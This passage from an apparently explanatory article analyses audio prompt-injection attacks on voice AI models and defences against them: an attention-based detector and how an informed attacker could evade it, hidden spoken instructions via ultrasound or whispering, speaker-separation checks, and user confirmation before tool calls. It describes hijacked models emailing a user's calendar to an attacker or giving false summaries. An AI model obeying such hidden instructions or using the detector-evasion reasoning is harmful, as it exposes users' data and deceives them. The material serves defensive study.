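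The attacker still gains by accepting a lower success rate in return for being detected less often. If success and detection are independent, an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against a detector that misses 7% of attempts will succeed unnoticed in about 6% of attempts. With a success rate of 80% and a miss rate of 31%, that rises to about 25%.

Missing more attacks would on its own have lowered precision only to about 0.97, so the larger drop suggests that the researchers also retrained the classifier on the new attacks. If they did, a classifier trained only on the original attack might have caught fewer than 69%. The informed attacker changed just one setting. Someone who added the classifier's score to the loss, as attackers have done with earlier detectors, could probably evade it more often.

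Precision would be much lower where attacks are rare. If half the test recordings were attacks, the original figures imply a false alarm rate of about 1.9%. At that rate, with one attack in every 1,000 recordings, only about 5% of alarms would be actual attacks. That could be tolerable if an alarm only led to an extra question for the user, but not if it blocked the recording.

Like Verma and colleagues' OmniGuard, the detector needs access to the model's internals. It also measures attention from words the model has generated, so an application would have to hold back the reply, and any tool call in it, until the check finished.

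### A second voice in the room

Attackers without the model's weights can play an instruction aloud while the user is speaking. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on 11 agents with ten ways of disguising the instruction, including ultrasound, noise-like distortion, whispering and foreign languages. The attacks succeeded 69.1% of the time on average against Gemini 3 Pro. The agents ran in a sandbox that recorded which tools they called, so the figure measures how often the agent followed the hidden instruction and doesn't prove that a finished product would carry it out.

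Liu and colleagues propose a defence that analyses the sound itself. It separates the mixture into tracks, extracts acoustic features from each and checks whether the tracks come from the same speaker. Users don't have to register their voices first, which suits devices that several people share. Detection accuracy reached 96%, but false alarms rose when many people were talking, as they might be on a train or in an office.

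The speaker check and the attention detector address different attacks. AudioHijack doesn't need a second voice, so separating speakers would probably not reveal it. A recording in the user's own cloned voice might also pass the speaker check.

### Asking before a tool acts

An application that asks the user to confirm before a tool does anything serious can limit the damage from attacks that no detector catches. Chen and colleagues saw this effect by accident in one test of an attack meant to make three models list the user's calendar and then email it to the attacker. The attack succeeded 95% of the time on Ultravox and 83% on Phi-4-Multimodal, but only 59% on Voxtral-Mini, which often asked for confirmation before sending the email. On single-step tasks, such as a web search or a download, the attack succeeded on Voxtral-Mini 89% to 96% of the time.

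The hijack itself had mostly worked on Voxtral-Mini, with the attacker's text appearing in the model's reply in 89% of attempts. The pause before the email prevented about a third of these hijacks from ending in theft.

The model's habit of asking for confirmation is a weak safeguard, though, because the attacker is steering what the model writes and could optimise the recording to make it skip the question. The application's own code can enforce confirmation more reliably by refusing to run the tool until the user approves. The approval should come through a channel that the recording can't reach, such as a button, since a hidden instruction could include a spoken "yes". The confirmation prompt should also show the actual recipient and contents, taken from the tool call rather than the model's description of it.

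Frequent requests for confirmation would wear users down, an objection Carlini and colleagues also made to warning beeps in 2016. People who approve ten harmless actions a day may approve the eleventh without reading it. Applications could ask for confirmation only before actions that send data out, spend money or can't be undone. They could also give the assistant fewer tools when it handles outside recordings, for example by removing its ability to send email when it is only summarising a video.

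These measures do not stop attacks carried out through the assistant's reply itself. A hijacked assistant can still give the user a false summary, claim that a recording is empty or show a phishing link, all without calling a tool.
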